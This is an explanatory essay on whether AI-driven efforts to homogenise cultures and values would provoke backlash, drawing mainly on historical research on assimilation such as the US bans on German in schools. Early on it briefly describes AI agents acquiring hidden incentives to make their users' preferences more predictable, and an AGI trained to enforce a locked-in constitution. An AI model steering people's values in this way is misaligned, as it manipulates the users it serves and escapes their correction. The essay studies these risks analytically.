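# Would attempts by AI to engineer cultural convergence provoke backlash?

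## What would engineered cultural convergence be, and what counts as backlash?

Cultural convergence happens when groups of people become more alike in language, values, norms or identity. Trade, migration and shared media cause much of it without anyone intending it. Engineered convergence is convergence that someone deliberately tries to bring about. Governments have attempted it many times, usually by pressing a minority to adopt the majority's language and habits. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the possibility of a larger attempt, in which AI systems, or the people who run them, try to bring the world's cultures and values together. Nobody has yet carried such an attempt through, so whether people would go along with it, or resist and hold harder to their own identities, can only be inferred from similar cases.

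The answer bears on the very long-term future. One attraction of convergence is peace. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), name globalisation as one possible cause of the moral convergence of recent centuries, since conformity lowers the risk of war and eases trade. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a level of technology at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated, partly because many people with different motives could get hold of it. On that argument, a narrower range of motives would be a protection. Moral agreement might also let people aim at a good future together, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it will arise on its own. They argue that people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways could end up with very different moral views, even with superintelligent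 advisers. They put more hope in bargains between groups that still disagree.

Convergence could also entrench a mistake. People who grew up with modern values will naturally see history's movement towards those values as progress, but that is no evidence that the values are right. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) takes the idea of "global value lock-in" from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. After such a lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have adopted before, and are very unlikely ever to adopt one from outside it. MacAskill explains how a dominant power could bring this about with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. It would train an AGI to enforce a chosen constitution, put the police and army under that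 AGI's control, store copies in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. Earlier rulers could not preserve their values this way, because they died and could not dictate the values of the next generation.

Or the attempt could fail, and leave the world more divided than it was before anyone tried.

### Who would be doing it

An AI system might push people toward cultural convergence without human direction or a grand plan. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make their users' preferences more predictable, presumably because predictable users are easier to satisfy.

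A developer might instead engineer the convergence, since the company that trains a model has a large say in its values. Having that say is not in itself engineered convergence. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic warns that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society", and lists "a homogenization of views" among the results to avoid. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, come closer to a programme of convergence. They write that developers can now train AIs to share the values of a techno-optimist, a party cadre or a devout traditionalist, but should not. They want every model to aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to local values only above that floor.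 Such a model would refuse to help arrange a bribe even where bribery is normal. Kazeev and Phan deny that the floor imposes alien standards, but people in such a place may well disagree.

Finally, a state can use AI as a tool. In March 2026, China's legislature passed the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress by 2,756 votes to three (Dang, 2026, *China: 'Ethnic unity' law sparks fears of forced integration*). Beijing says the law is meant to build a sense of "national community" (Wei, 2026, *Why China’s ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*). Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, expect AI to help enforce it by detecting forbidden content, learning minority languages well enough to police them, and generating material the state wants people to see. The models they tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, so detection is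 weaker than outsiders tend to assume.

Engineered convergence differs from drift, in which AI changes a culture without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives the example of automated moderation. Platforms install it to reduce harmful conflict, but it may also remove productive disagreement and so push a culture towards conformity. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats such changes as especially serious because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state.

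Tomašev and colleagues put drift into mathematics. In their model every person has an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of that person's values. Write $V$ for the values and $M$ for the estimate. At each step the estimate moves a little towards the person:

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the speed at which the assistant learns. The person moves a little towards the estimate, by $\alpha(M - V)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence. People's values also change at random, and move towards those of their neighbours in a social network and towards whatever values suit their surroundings. Nobody in this imaginary society wants people to be alike, but strong ties between neighbours can still wipe out its subcultures. Strong influence from the assistants holds people to their own past values when circumstances have changed.

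Drift becomes engineered convergence when a company or a ministry replaces everyone's separate $M$ with a single target $G$, so that the pull becomes $\alpha(G - V)$. If nothing else acts on a person, each step leaves $1-\alpha$ of the previous distance to $G$. Backlash would correspond to a negative $\alpha$, which makes the distance grow at every step. None of the four terms in the model's basic rule drives people away from an influence, so a simulation that uses only that rule cannot produce a backlash, however strong the influence is.

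### The means, in order of force

| Means | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default influence | Shapes what people come across first, and asks nothing of them | A recommender system that favours some songs or opinions |
| Open persuasion | Argues for a change that people can refuse | A public vaccination campaign |
| Incentives | Rewards those who change | Land allotments to Native Americans in the early twentieth century |
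| Schooling | Teaches children the majority's language and outlook | The expansion of primary schools in nineteenth-century France |
| Prohibition | Forbids a minority's language or customs | Bans on German in the schools of several US states after the First World War |
| Removal of children | Separates children from the families who would pass the culture on | Residential schools for Indigenous children in Canada |

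The table ranks the means by how little choice they leave, not by how well they work. In *Explaining Assimilation*, an essay on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, the Stanford political scientist Vasiliki Fouka says that the land allotments and the French schools achieved their aim, while the bans on German backfired.

Real campaigns combine several means. Under the Chinese law, Mandarin is the basic language of instruction. Language Log's *Language Policy at the Chinese National People’s Congress (NPC)* (2026) notes that the law also obliges media companies and internet providers to promote the Communist Party's ethnic policy, and forbids parents to instil ideas "detrimental to ethnic unity and progress" in their children. An AI company by itself has fewer means. It can set defaults and persuade, and it can teach where schools adopt its products, but it cannot outlaw a language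 or take away a child. It may, however, be able to persuade more precisely. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes systems that draw on vast cultural databases to tailor their persuasion to a particular group or person, which no human propagandist could do for millions of people at once.

### What counts as backlash

Assimilation means that a minority adopts the majority's culture and gives up its own, by choice or under compulsion. Integration means that a minority participates fully in the wider society, whether or not it keeps its own culture. A campaign for assimilation can therefore fail while integration succeeds. Policies called "integration" cover both. *Framing Matters* (Manatschal 2022) uses the term for access to state jobs, votes for non-citizens and the right to an Islamic burial, but also for demands that immigrants adapt their culture or language.

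Backlash is a result opposite to the one intended by a campaign to promote cultural convergence, such as a stronger minority identity. A campaign that has no effect has not produced backlash. Fouka (2023) lists studies of the early twentieth-century United States that found no effect from nation-building through schools, alongside studies of Turkey and Prussia that found backlash.

Outward compliance is harder to classify because it may or may not become sincere belief later. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the case to argue that outward conformity often becomes real belief eventually. But under the Spanish Inquisition, many Jews and Muslims accepted Catholicism in public and kept their old practices in private, so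 counting baptisms would have overstated the number of sincere converts.

Averages can also mislead. Suppose a minority has 100 families, all equally attached to its traditions, and the government bans those traditions from school. Fifty families let them go, while the other fifty start private classes and become stricter than before. Average attachment may be unchanged, in which case a survey that reported only the average would miss both changes. Fouka's essay gives a reason to expect such a split. People who can easily pass into the majority have an incentive to leave the minority, while those most culturally distant from the majority can more easily restore their self-respect by committing further to the minority.

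Backlash also occurs at different levels and on very different timescales. A person may move away from a message's conclusion within minutes of reading it, often out of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom. Over a lifetime, people express their identity in bigger decisions, such as whom they marry and what they name their children. Group leaders may tighten the rules and ask members for more demanding proofs of loyalty. Fouka cites work that traces the rise of ultra-Orthodox Jewish sects in nineteenth-century Europe partly to assimilationist policies.

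In national politics, the people who react need not be the ones under pressure. *Backlash to policy decisions* uses "opinion backlash" for growing intolerance among some majority citizens after a government extends rights to immigrants. Derks (2024), in *Popular Backlash to Language Assimilation Regimes*, asks under what conditions a short-term backlash against language restrictions might evolve into greater national unity in the long term. If that happens, studies of the same policy conducted thirty years apart could report opposite results and both be right.

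The parts of a culture also don't all move together. After the First World War, several US states barred German from their schools, and German later faded as the everyday language of most German-American families. But German identity strengthened among those affected by the bans. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2016) found that they were more likely to marry within their ethnic group and to give their children decidedly German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. Someone who measured only language would have concluded that assimilation was going well.

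The choice of measure therefore matters. *The Economics of Nation-Building* (Rohner and Zhuravskaya, 2024) reviews studies that use surveys about identity, laboratory methods taken into the field, and observation of actions that signal identity. Names and marriages, which belong to the last group, have an advantage over surveys because people choose them for their own reasons, whereas a member of a minority under pressure may give the survey answer that seems safe.

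### How researchers tell backlash from ordinary change

Many minorities grow more like the majority over time whatever the government does, so a campaign has to be judged against what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers try to reconstruct it using two study designs.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose that in an invented country, the northern province bans the minority's language from schools in 1920 and the southern province does not. Over the next thirty years, the share of minority members who marry within the group falls from 82% to 76% in the north and from 78% to 63% in the south. The decline is 6 points with the ban and 15 without it, so the estimate is that the ban raised marriage within the group by 9 points. This is backlash, even though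 the share fell in both provinces. An official who looked only at the north would miss it and say that the ban had helped a little. The estimate assumes that the north, without its ban, would have changed as much as the south did, so a war or a factory closure in only one of the provinces would bias it.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off or border that determines who is exposed. Suppose another government requires schooling in the majority language for every child born from 1 January 1900. Children born that January and the December before grow up in the same villages, through the same wars and harvests. If 47% of the younger children later give their own children minority names, against 40% of the older ones, the schooling probably caused the 7-point gap. This works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off, and the result strictly applies only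 to people near it.

State campaigns suit these designs because a law takes effect on a known date and within known borders, and the oldest campaigns happened long enough ago for researchers to follow families into the next generation. They are also the clearest cases of an identifiable actor trying to change who other people were, which makes them the closest evidence on engineered convergence by AI. But a result from one state campaign does not necessarily apply to another. Fouka describes a credible causal study as "something like a proof of existence": it can show that a law can cause a backlash, but it cannot by itself establish when another law will.

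The difference is even greater with AI. A German-American family in 1920 knew that the state had banned German from the school, and roughly what the state wanted from them. Someone whose AI assistant has gradually shifted their views may never notice, or may blame a company for a change that nobody planned. The family could also gain jobs and social standing by joining the majority. A convergence of all the world's cultures would offer no such majority unless one existing culture served as the model for the rest.

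## Why would pressure to assimilate strengthen an identity?

Some explanations of backlash start with an individual's irritation at being pressured, and others with what parents and communities do to keep the next generation in the group. These explanations could all be true at once, but they differ on which groups would react and whether people have to notice the pressure in order to resist it.

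### Threatened freedom and rejection

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. As *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) describes it, a person believes she is free to do or think something, and whatever makes that harder threatens her freedom. The threat produces reactance, which drives her to win the freedom back. Attempted persuasion counts as a threat, so a government can provoke reactance without banning anything. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, the freedoms at stake include the freedom not to commit to any position. Assimilation campaigns often threaten that freedom. A farmer who has never asked himself whether he is Breton or French may resent a schoolmaster who makes him choose.

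People also value a freedom more once somebody threatens it, according to *Unveiling the effects of consumers' psychological distance on their reactance*, which applied reactance theory to restaurant visits under Covid-19 restrictions. Most often they restore the freedom by objecting or by doing the opposite of what they were told. They can also criticize whoever made the threat, which *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* describes as an indirect route. This is easier because they can do it while complying. For example, a parent can complain about the school inspector at home and still send the children to the new school.

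The early steps of the chain have good support. Researchers measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, and recent meta-analyses cited in *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* (2026) link both to a perceived threat to freedom. But reactance experiments mostly record people's reactions soon after they see a message, so something else has to sustain an identity until people marry and name their children.

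Exclusion, like pressure to assimilate, may strengthen an identity. Nyla Branscombe and colleagues developed the rejection-identification model in the 1990s. As *A Longitudinal Mediation Analysis of the Interrelations among Exclusionary Immigration Policy* (2023) describes it, people who feel rejected by the dominant group turn to a group where they belong, which protects their self-esteem. According to *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?*, the effect should be strongest when they think the treatment is unjustified. A campaign that calls a language backward while ordering its speakers to join the nation both rejects them and pressures them to assimilate.

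The evidence for this model is mixed. *Consequences of Perceived Personal and Group Discrimination* lists supporting studies of women, older adults, and Black and Latino Americans, but also several studies that found partial support or none. Much of the support is correlational, and people who identify strongly with a group may notice more discrimination against it. Studies that follow the same people over time support the model less. *Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents’ Acculturation Profiles of Identification* analysed 1,016 minority pupils in Germany over three years. Pupils who reported more discrimination were less likely to identify weakly or moderately with their ethnic group at the start, but discrimination did not predict whose identity changed afterwards. A six-year study of Mexican-origin adolescents, described in *Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect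 and Discrimination-Based Stress* (2025), found the opposite of a backlash, with adolescents feeling less sure and less positive about being Mexican a year after discrimination against them increased. These studies concern everyday discrimination rather than a state campaign, but they give reason to doubt that mistreatment reliably makes people prouder of who they are.

### Alienated pupils and stricter communities

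The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argued in 2002 that every school promotes an ideal of what a student should be. Pupils close to the ideal gain self-respect by working towards it. A pupil who can't reach it because of his accent or religion would give up a lot by trying and still fall short, so he may be happier with an identity in which success at school doesn't matter. Fouka notes that this could explain the clashes between immigrant pupils and Americanising schools in the early twentieth century. Pupils should be less likely to reject a school that has a broader ideal, or several.

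People's choices about whether to assimilate reinforce one another. Bisin, Patacchini and colleagues (2011), in *Formation and persistence of oppositional identities*, summarise Akerlof and Kranton's later work on Black Americans who must decide whether to join a mostly white mainstream. White people may never fully accept those who join. Whichever choice people make, they also lose more when other Black workers make the opposite one. A small change in the pressure to assimilate could therefore lead a whole neighbourhood to join or to stay out.

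Communities can respond too, by changing what they ask of members. Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, explains backlash at the group level with the economist Laurence Iannaccone's theory of club goods. A congregation produces things its members enjoy together, such as worship and mutual help, and it produces less of them when many members contribute little. Suppose 20 members out of 100 give ten hours a week and the other 80 give one, for an average of 2.8 hours. If the elders impose a strict dress code and the 80 leave, the average rises to ten hours, and belonging is worth more to everyone who stays. Pressure to assimilate gives the elders a reason to do this, because half-committed members contribute even less when they have better prospects outside the group.

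Carvalho and Koyama (2017), in *Education, identity, and community*, describe such a split after the emancipation of Europe's Jews in the nineteenth century. In Germany, non-religious and Reform Jews took up education in far greater numbers. In the poorer parts of Eastern Europe, Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox communities restricted secular education more than ever before and cut themselves off from the surrounding society.

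The half-hearted members of the imaginary congregation left, so a survey of those who remained would show a stronger identity even though nobody had become more devout. A study of backlash therefore has to count the people who left as well. Fouka's research on German Americans includes them by classifying people by where their parents were born.

Schooling raises the earnings of minorities but can also draw their children away from their culture. In the first version of *Resisting Education*, Carvalho and Koyama (2013) argued that minorities therefore take less schooling than the pay alone would justify. Greater rewards for skill can lead less able members of the minority to cut their education further. The paper that replaced it under the same title, by Carvalho, Koyama and Williams (2024), distinguishes dropping out from "tuning out", where children stay in school but their families counteract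 its message at home, and from "turning out", where a community organises to change the curriculum or found its own schools. In their model, tuning out keeps a culture alive, while dropping out only delays its disappearance and lowers its members' income.

Carvalho and colleagues give England's poorer pupils as an example of dropping out. Between 2005 and 2010, 25.8% of white pupils eligible for free school meals got the exam results usually needed for university, compared with 68.4% of eligible Chinese pupils. They attribute the gap to a school system that white working-class families have long associated with middle-class values. That may be part of the explanation, but the ambition of recent migrant families would produce the same gap.

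### What parents do when schools stop helping

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) gives the most precise account of why a campaign might backfire. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents love their children but judge their children's lives by their own tastes, which the paper calls "imperfect empathy". A devout mother wants her son to be happy, and thinks he will be happiest if he is devout. So parents spend time and money passing on their culture, and through what is called parental substitution, they spend more when they expect the outside world to do less of it for them.

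Let $d$ be the parents' effort, measured as the chance that they form the child's identity at home. If they don't succeed, the child copies someone at school or among his peers, and $m$ is the chance that this person passes on the minority's culture. The child keeps the culture with probability

$$P = m + (1-m)\,d$$

Suppose that parents gain $A$ if the child keeps the culture and that effort costs them $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$, so that each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. They choose $d$ to make $A\,[m+(1-m)d]-\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ as large as possible, which gives

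$$d = v(1-m), \qquad v = \frac{A}{c}$$

Here $v$ is how much parents care about their culture divided by how hard it is for them to pass it on. It is high for parents who care a lot or can pass their culture on easily.

Now a government removes the minority's language and history from the schools, and $m$ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The results for three kinds of family are below. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real group.

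| Attachment over cost, $v$ | Effort before | Effort after | $P$ before | $P$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 74.1% | 82.9% |

All three kinds of family try harder. Only the most attached try hard enough to more than replace what the school has stopped doing.

A small cut in $m$ increases the share of children who acquire the culture when $d$ is above one half. Suppose $m$ falls by one percentage point. The direct loss is only $1-d$ of a point, because children who have already acquired the culture at home don't look for a model at school. Parents respond by raising $d$ by $v$ points. Each of those points adds $1-m$ of a point, since some of the children would have picked up the culture anyway, so the gain is $v(1-m)$. This equals $d$, which is larger than the loss once $d$ exceeds one half. For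 a big cut like the one in the table, the average of $d$ before and after the cut has to exceed one half.

When $v$ is 0.5 or less, effort can't exceed one half, so no cut in $m$ can backfire by this route. For families with intermediate $v$, a moderate campaign can work even though an extreme one backfires. At $v=0.6$, cutting $m$ from 0.3 to 0.17 lowers $P$ from 59.4% to 58.3%, but cutting it to zero raises $P$ to 60%.

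The minority can shrink despite a backlash, as in the invented northern province. If 82.9% of each generation keep the culture, nobody joins from outside and families are the same size as everyone else's, about 57% of the original number remain after three generations. Without the campaign, about 41% would remain.

The model also assumes that parents can respond. Poor parents may have no time to teach a language after work, and some governments try to control what children learn at home as well as at school. China's ethnic unity law bans parents from instilling "detrimental" ideas, which is an attempt to lower $d$ directly.

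### Peers as a multiplier

Families rarely act alone. When one family starts a Sunday class in the old language, the neighbours' children have someone to speak it with, and the neighbours' own efforts become more worthwhile. Fouka adds this to the model by supposing that a child who resists assimilation enjoys his culture more when his peers are strongly attached to it. Write $b$ for the strength of this peer effect. In the notation used above, parents' effort becomes

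$$d = \frac{v(1-m)}{1-b(1-m)}$$

The denominator is less than one, so dividing by it amplifies whatever the parents would have done otherwise. This amplification grows as $m$ falls, so the campaign itself strengthens it. The effort at which a campaign starts to backfire drops from one half to $\frac{1-b(1-m)}{2-b(1-m)}$, or about 39% when $b=0.5$ and $m=0.3$.

For the least attached families in the table ($v=0.5$), the campaign lowered $P$ by four points when there was no peer effect. With a peer effect of $b=0.5$, their effort rises from 0.54 to 0.82, and $P$ rises from 67.7% to 83.6%. Parents who care only moderately about their culture can therefore produce a backlash, provided their children spend time together.

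Fouka's model also includes minority parents who are already assimilated and want their children to be. These parents make less effort themselves when the school also pushes assimilation. In the model, the gap between their children and those of parents who resist always widens, even if the average doesn't change.

### Do small groups survive?

Bisin and Verdier were mainly interested in whether different cultures survive side by side. If $q$ is a group's share of the population, $d_i$ its parents' effort and $d_j$ the effort of everyone else, the share changes at the rate

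$$\dot q = q(1-q)(d_i - d_j)$$

A cultural group grows when its parents try harder than other parents to pass on their culture. Majority parents can make less effort because their children will meet the majority's culture everywhere. Minority parents can't rely on that, so they try harder as their group shrinks, until both groups' parents try equally hard and the shrinking stops. Both cultures then survive indefinitely, whereas in models where people imitate whoever is most successful, one culture takes over.

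The result depends on home and society being substitutes, so that parents can make up for a society that doesn't pass on their culture. Bisin and Verdier also model a case, "It takes a village to raise a child", in which parents succeed only if the child also meets someone outside the family who shares their culture. Parents in a small group then make less effort because it is often wasted, and the group dies out if its share of the population is too low. Language may be closer to this case than religion is. Parents can teach a prayer at home, but a child who has nobody else to speak the language with will probably stop speaking it.

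Data on religion in the United States suggest that both forces operate. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004, as reported by Bisin and colleagues) used surveys from 1972 to 1996 and found that religious minorities try harder than majorities to marry within the group, and that they socialise their children more strictly. But among minorities, effort rose with the group's share of the population, because the smallest groups found it very hard to keep children in the faith. Effort fell only as a group approached a majority.

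### Fewer but more intense holdouts

A campaign can also succeed with most people while strengthening the identity of the rest. In the 2011 model of Bisin and colleagues, members of a minority are either "mainstream", meaning they accept the majority's values, or "oppositional", meaning they reject them. Children acquire one of these outlooks from their parents or a role model, then choose how intensely to hold it. Dealing with people who have different values is unpleasant. A stronger identity makes it less so but takes effort to build, so people build stronger identities when they expect to meet more disagreement.

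In this model, if the government raises the rewards for joining the majority, mainstream parents try harder to pass on their outlook and oppositional parents try less hard, so there are fewer opponents over the generations. Those who remain are surrounded by people who disagree with them, and their identity grows more intense. Fouka expects a language ban to have the same effect in the model, leaving "fewer but more intensely oppositional types". Ten people who would go to prison for their language could be harder to govern than thirty who only complained.

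By the same reasoning, moving minority families into majority neighbourhoods could backfire. It exposes their children to more mainstream role models, which favours assimilation, but also to more of the encounters that harden identities. Bisin and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Thornton and others, in which African American parents were less likely to teach their children about their racial identity in mostly Black neighbourhoods than in half-white ones. *Bend It Like Beckham*, a later study by Bisin, Patacchini and colleagues, likewise found more intense ethnic identities in mixed neighbourhoods than in segregated ones. But families choose where to live, so these comparisons can't show that the neighbours caused the difference.

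Harassment by the majority also makes joining the mainstream less rewarding and strengthens the identity of those who refuse. If the harassers are reacting to opposition, harassment and opposition can increase each other. The model can then settle in either of two stable states, one with little harassment and few opponents, the other with a lot of both. Two countries that pass the same law could therefore end up with different levels of harassment and opposition.

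### Where the predictions conflict

| Theory | Size of the group | Initial attachment | What people have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | No direct prediction | People react more when the freedom already mattered to them | A threat to their freedom |
| Rejection-identification | No direct prediction | Even weakly attached people may react, if the majority rejects them | Unfair treatment of their group |
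| School ideals | No direct prediction | Pupils furthest from the ideal react most | An ideal they can't meet |
| Club goods | Small groups can enforce strict rules more easily | Committed members stay and others leave | Members drifting away |
| Cultural transmission | Parents in small groups try harder, unless they need a community's help | Backlash needs parents who already make a large effort | Children losing the culture, whatever the cause |
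| Oppositional identity | Opposition survives more easily in a large group, but growth can also weaken it | Strong opposition is more likely to last | People with different values |

The models of Fouka and of Carvalho and colleagues reach seemingly contradictory conclusions about group size because they measure effects on different groups. Fouka models the children of resisting families and finds that a backlash is more likely when the minority is small, a prediction she tested on German-Americans. Carvalho and colleagues consider the whole population, where strong schooling also stops children of mainstream families from drifting into the alternative culture. If mainstream families are numerous, that gain outweighs any backlash among the others, so a policymaker needs to hold back only if the resisting group is large. For the children of resisting families alone, the equations of Carvalho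 and colleagues give the same threshold as before, and stronger indoctrination backfires once parental effort exceeds one half.

Carvalho and colleagues also use "backlash" more loosely. In their main numerical example, a small elite uses schools to promote its culture to families who are very strongly attached to another. The share of the population that ends up with the elite's culture is 9% with culturally neutral schools, 20% with the strongest possible indoctrination, and 36% with a policy that adjusts its strength over time and settles at about 64% of the maximum. They call the gap between 36% and 20% a backlash. It isn't one by the stricter definition, because the strongest indoctrination still more than doubled the elite's share compared with neutral schools. When they made the resisting families only half as attached to their culture, stronger indoctrination always worked better.

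Most of the theories imply that people strongly attached to their group will resist pressure to assimilate and that others will drift away from the group. The exception is rejection-identification, which implies that a person who had half forgotten his origins might return to them after the majority reminded him that he would never belong. If that is right, pressure could provoke backlash even in a well-assimilated group.

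They differ most in whether people have to notice the pressure. Reactance requires a perceived threat, so a campaign that nobody noticed would provoke none. Parents in the transmission model respond when they see their children losing the culture, whether the cause is a campaign they don't know about or a popular television channel. If the most attached families in the first table didn't notice that $m$ had fallen to 0.1, their effort would stay at 0.63, and the share of their children who kept the culture would fall from 74.1% to 66.7% instead of rising to 82.9%.

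## What did the American bans on German in schools do?

After the First World War, many US states required all schools to teach in English, and Ohio and Indiana specifically banned German. Neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky also had German communities but passed no such law. Researchers can therefore compare the two pairs of states, using census records to follow the schoolboys of 1919 into adult life.

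### From bilingual schools to the laws of 1919

In 1900, German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the US population. They had the largest and oldest system of private schools of any immigrant group, and churches ran most of them. Minnesota had 308 parochial schools with 38,853 pupils in 1917, and more than two thirds of the schools taught in both German and English. Fouka recounts in her 2016 working paper on the bans that some public schools in Cincinnati and Indianapolis also taught in German for half the day. German parents liked this arrangement, and school officials supported it because it drew German children out of private schools that seemed to isolate the German community.

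Wisconsin had already tried compulsion in 1889 with a law that also covered private schools, but Lutherans and Catholics fought it so fiercely that the state repealed it two years later.

Before the war, few Americans thought of Germans as a problem. A group of professionals who rated immigrant nationalities in 1908 put Germans above the English. Opinion began to turn in 1915, when a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* with many Americans on board, and became openly hostile when the United States entered the war in 1917. A mob in Illinois lynched a German named Robert Prager. Elsewhere, people forced German-Americans to buy war bonds or kiss the flag, and a network of up to 250,000 volunteers watched them for signs of disloyalty. The governor of Iowa demanded that people speak English on trains and over the telephone.

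Legislators could do little about what adults spoke at home, so they turned to the schools. In 1919 alone, sixteen states made English the only language of instruction, according to *Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?* (Lleras-Muney and Shertzer, 2015). English-only laws that covered private as well as public schools applied to about 15% of pupils in 1910 and 47% in 1920. Most still allowed German as a foreign language. Ohio's law went further and banned elementary schools from teaching German below the eighth grade, and Indiana's had almost the same wording.

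The bans lasted four years. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the US Supreme Court ruled that a similar Nebraska law violated the Fourteenth Amendment, and the ruling ended such restrictions on private schools nationwide.

### Following the schoolboys

Fouka identified 30,987 males in the 1920 census who were born in the US between 1880 and 1916, had two German-born parents, and lived in the counties on either side of the border between the two states with a ban and the two without. She found 14,593 of them in at least one of the 1930 and 1940 censuses by matching the sound of their names, their birthplace and their year of birth.

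She uses difference-in-differences. Boys born in 1903 or later were young enough that the law required them to be in school during the ban, while older boys had already left.

She measured the Germanness of the names these men gave their own children with an index:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{p_G}{p_G + p_N}$$

Here $p_G$ is the share of German immigrants with the name and $p_N$ is the share of everyone else with it. A name three times as common among Germans as among others scores 75. Hans scores 96 and Otto 94, while Clyde and Russell score zero because no German immigrant in the sample had either name.

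For marriage, she checked whether a man's wife in 1930 was of German descent. For loyalty to the United States, she checked whether men had volunteered for the Army or been drafted, which their serial numbers usually show. This data came from separate Army records on 897 sons of German parents who enlisted between 1940 and 1942.

The table gives her estimates of what the ban changed. It also includes men who had a German father but a non-German mother.

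| Outcome | Two German parents | German father only | How often a random "ban" did as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Germanness of children's names | Up about 54% | Down about 17% | 4% |
| Germanness of first son's name | Up about 89% | No clear change | 2% |
| German wife | Up 6.6 points | Up 1.8 points | 18% |
| Volunteered for the Army | Down 9.0 points | Down 9.5 points | 1% |

The last column covers only men with two German parents. To produce it, Fouka assigned imaginary bans at random 10,000 times and counted how often they appeared to have as large an effect as the real bans.

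The ban made the sons of two German parents less assimilated on all three measures. Fouka compares the change in names to a father choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. The fall in volunteering is also large, since only about 13% of the younger men volunteered.

Several details suggest that the bans were responsible. Among men born too early to be affected, naming habits showed no sustained divergence between the two pairs of states. The effect on names was greatest for those born between 1907 and 1912, who spent the most time under the ban. Italian-Americans of the same ages in the same states, who had not been taking German lessons, didn't volunteer any less. Leaving out Cincinnati, by far the largest city in the area, made little difference to the results on names and marriage.

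### How firm are the estimates?

The result on marriage is the weakest. In Fouka's simplest calculation, men under the ban were 6.6 percentage points *less* likely to have a German wife, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimate becomes positive once she adjusts for the size of the German and total populations in each state. This adjustment is reasonable, because a man who wants a German wife may not find one if few Germans live nearby, but a finding that depends on it deserves less confidence. The men affected by the ban were also at most 27 in 1930, so the data cover only those who married young. When she looked at English-only laws across the whole country, the rise was about 2 points, from an average of 37.5%.

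Fouka's estimates also changed between drafts. Her doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Culture and Identity* (2015), put the rise in marriage within the group at 1 to 8 points and the fall in volunteering at 10 to 12. The 2016 paper put the rise in marriage at 6 to 9 points and the fall in volunteering at 7 to 9. Between the two, she replaced searches on the genealogy website Ancestry.com with her own matching of the full census, which linked fewer men. She also added men who enlisted in 1940 and 1941 to those who enlisted in 1942, which raised the number with German parents from 485 to 897.

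This probably explains why some accounts give a much smaller effect on marriage. Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration* puts it at about 1 percentage point on a base of 40%, which matches the bottom of the range in the thesis. Fouka's 2020 article keeps all three findings, including the increase in marriage within the group. The direction of the effect has therefore stayed the same in each revision, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 points.

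A more basic problem is that the study compares only four states. The random check in the table assigned imaginary bans to separate birth years, but a real ban affected all the boys in a state for several years running, and so did anything else that happened there at the time. The check therefore makes the results look firmer than they are. A fairer check would assign imaginary bans to whole states, but there are only six ways to pick two states out of four. Even the most extreme result would come up by chance one time in six, so such a test could never give strong evidence.

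The volunteering result is also weak because it is based on only about 70 volunteers, fewer than 8% of the 897 men. All 897 joined the Army, so the figures compare volunteers with conscripts and leave out men who stayed at home. Some men also volunteered only because they expected to be drafted and volunteers had more say over which unit they joined.

The evidence on names is the best of the three because it has the largest sample and the estimated effects are consistent in sign. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Many names in the sample score zero on the index, and zero has no logarithm, so Fouka added a small number to every score before calculating percentage changes. The percentages depend partly on the number she picked. The evidence on names is also not fully independent of the evidence on marriages, because a man with a German wife is presumably more likely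 to give his son a German name.

### Which families reacted

In the model of cultural transmission, a ban backfires when parents who already work hard to pass on their culture respond by working harder. Sons of mixed marriages should therefore react less, assuming that Germans who married non-Germans cared less about passing on their culture. The data on names and marriages fit this prediction. If anything, the ban led the sons of mixed couples to give their children names that were less German, so it may have assimilated them as intended, while it pushed the sons of two German parents away from assimilation.

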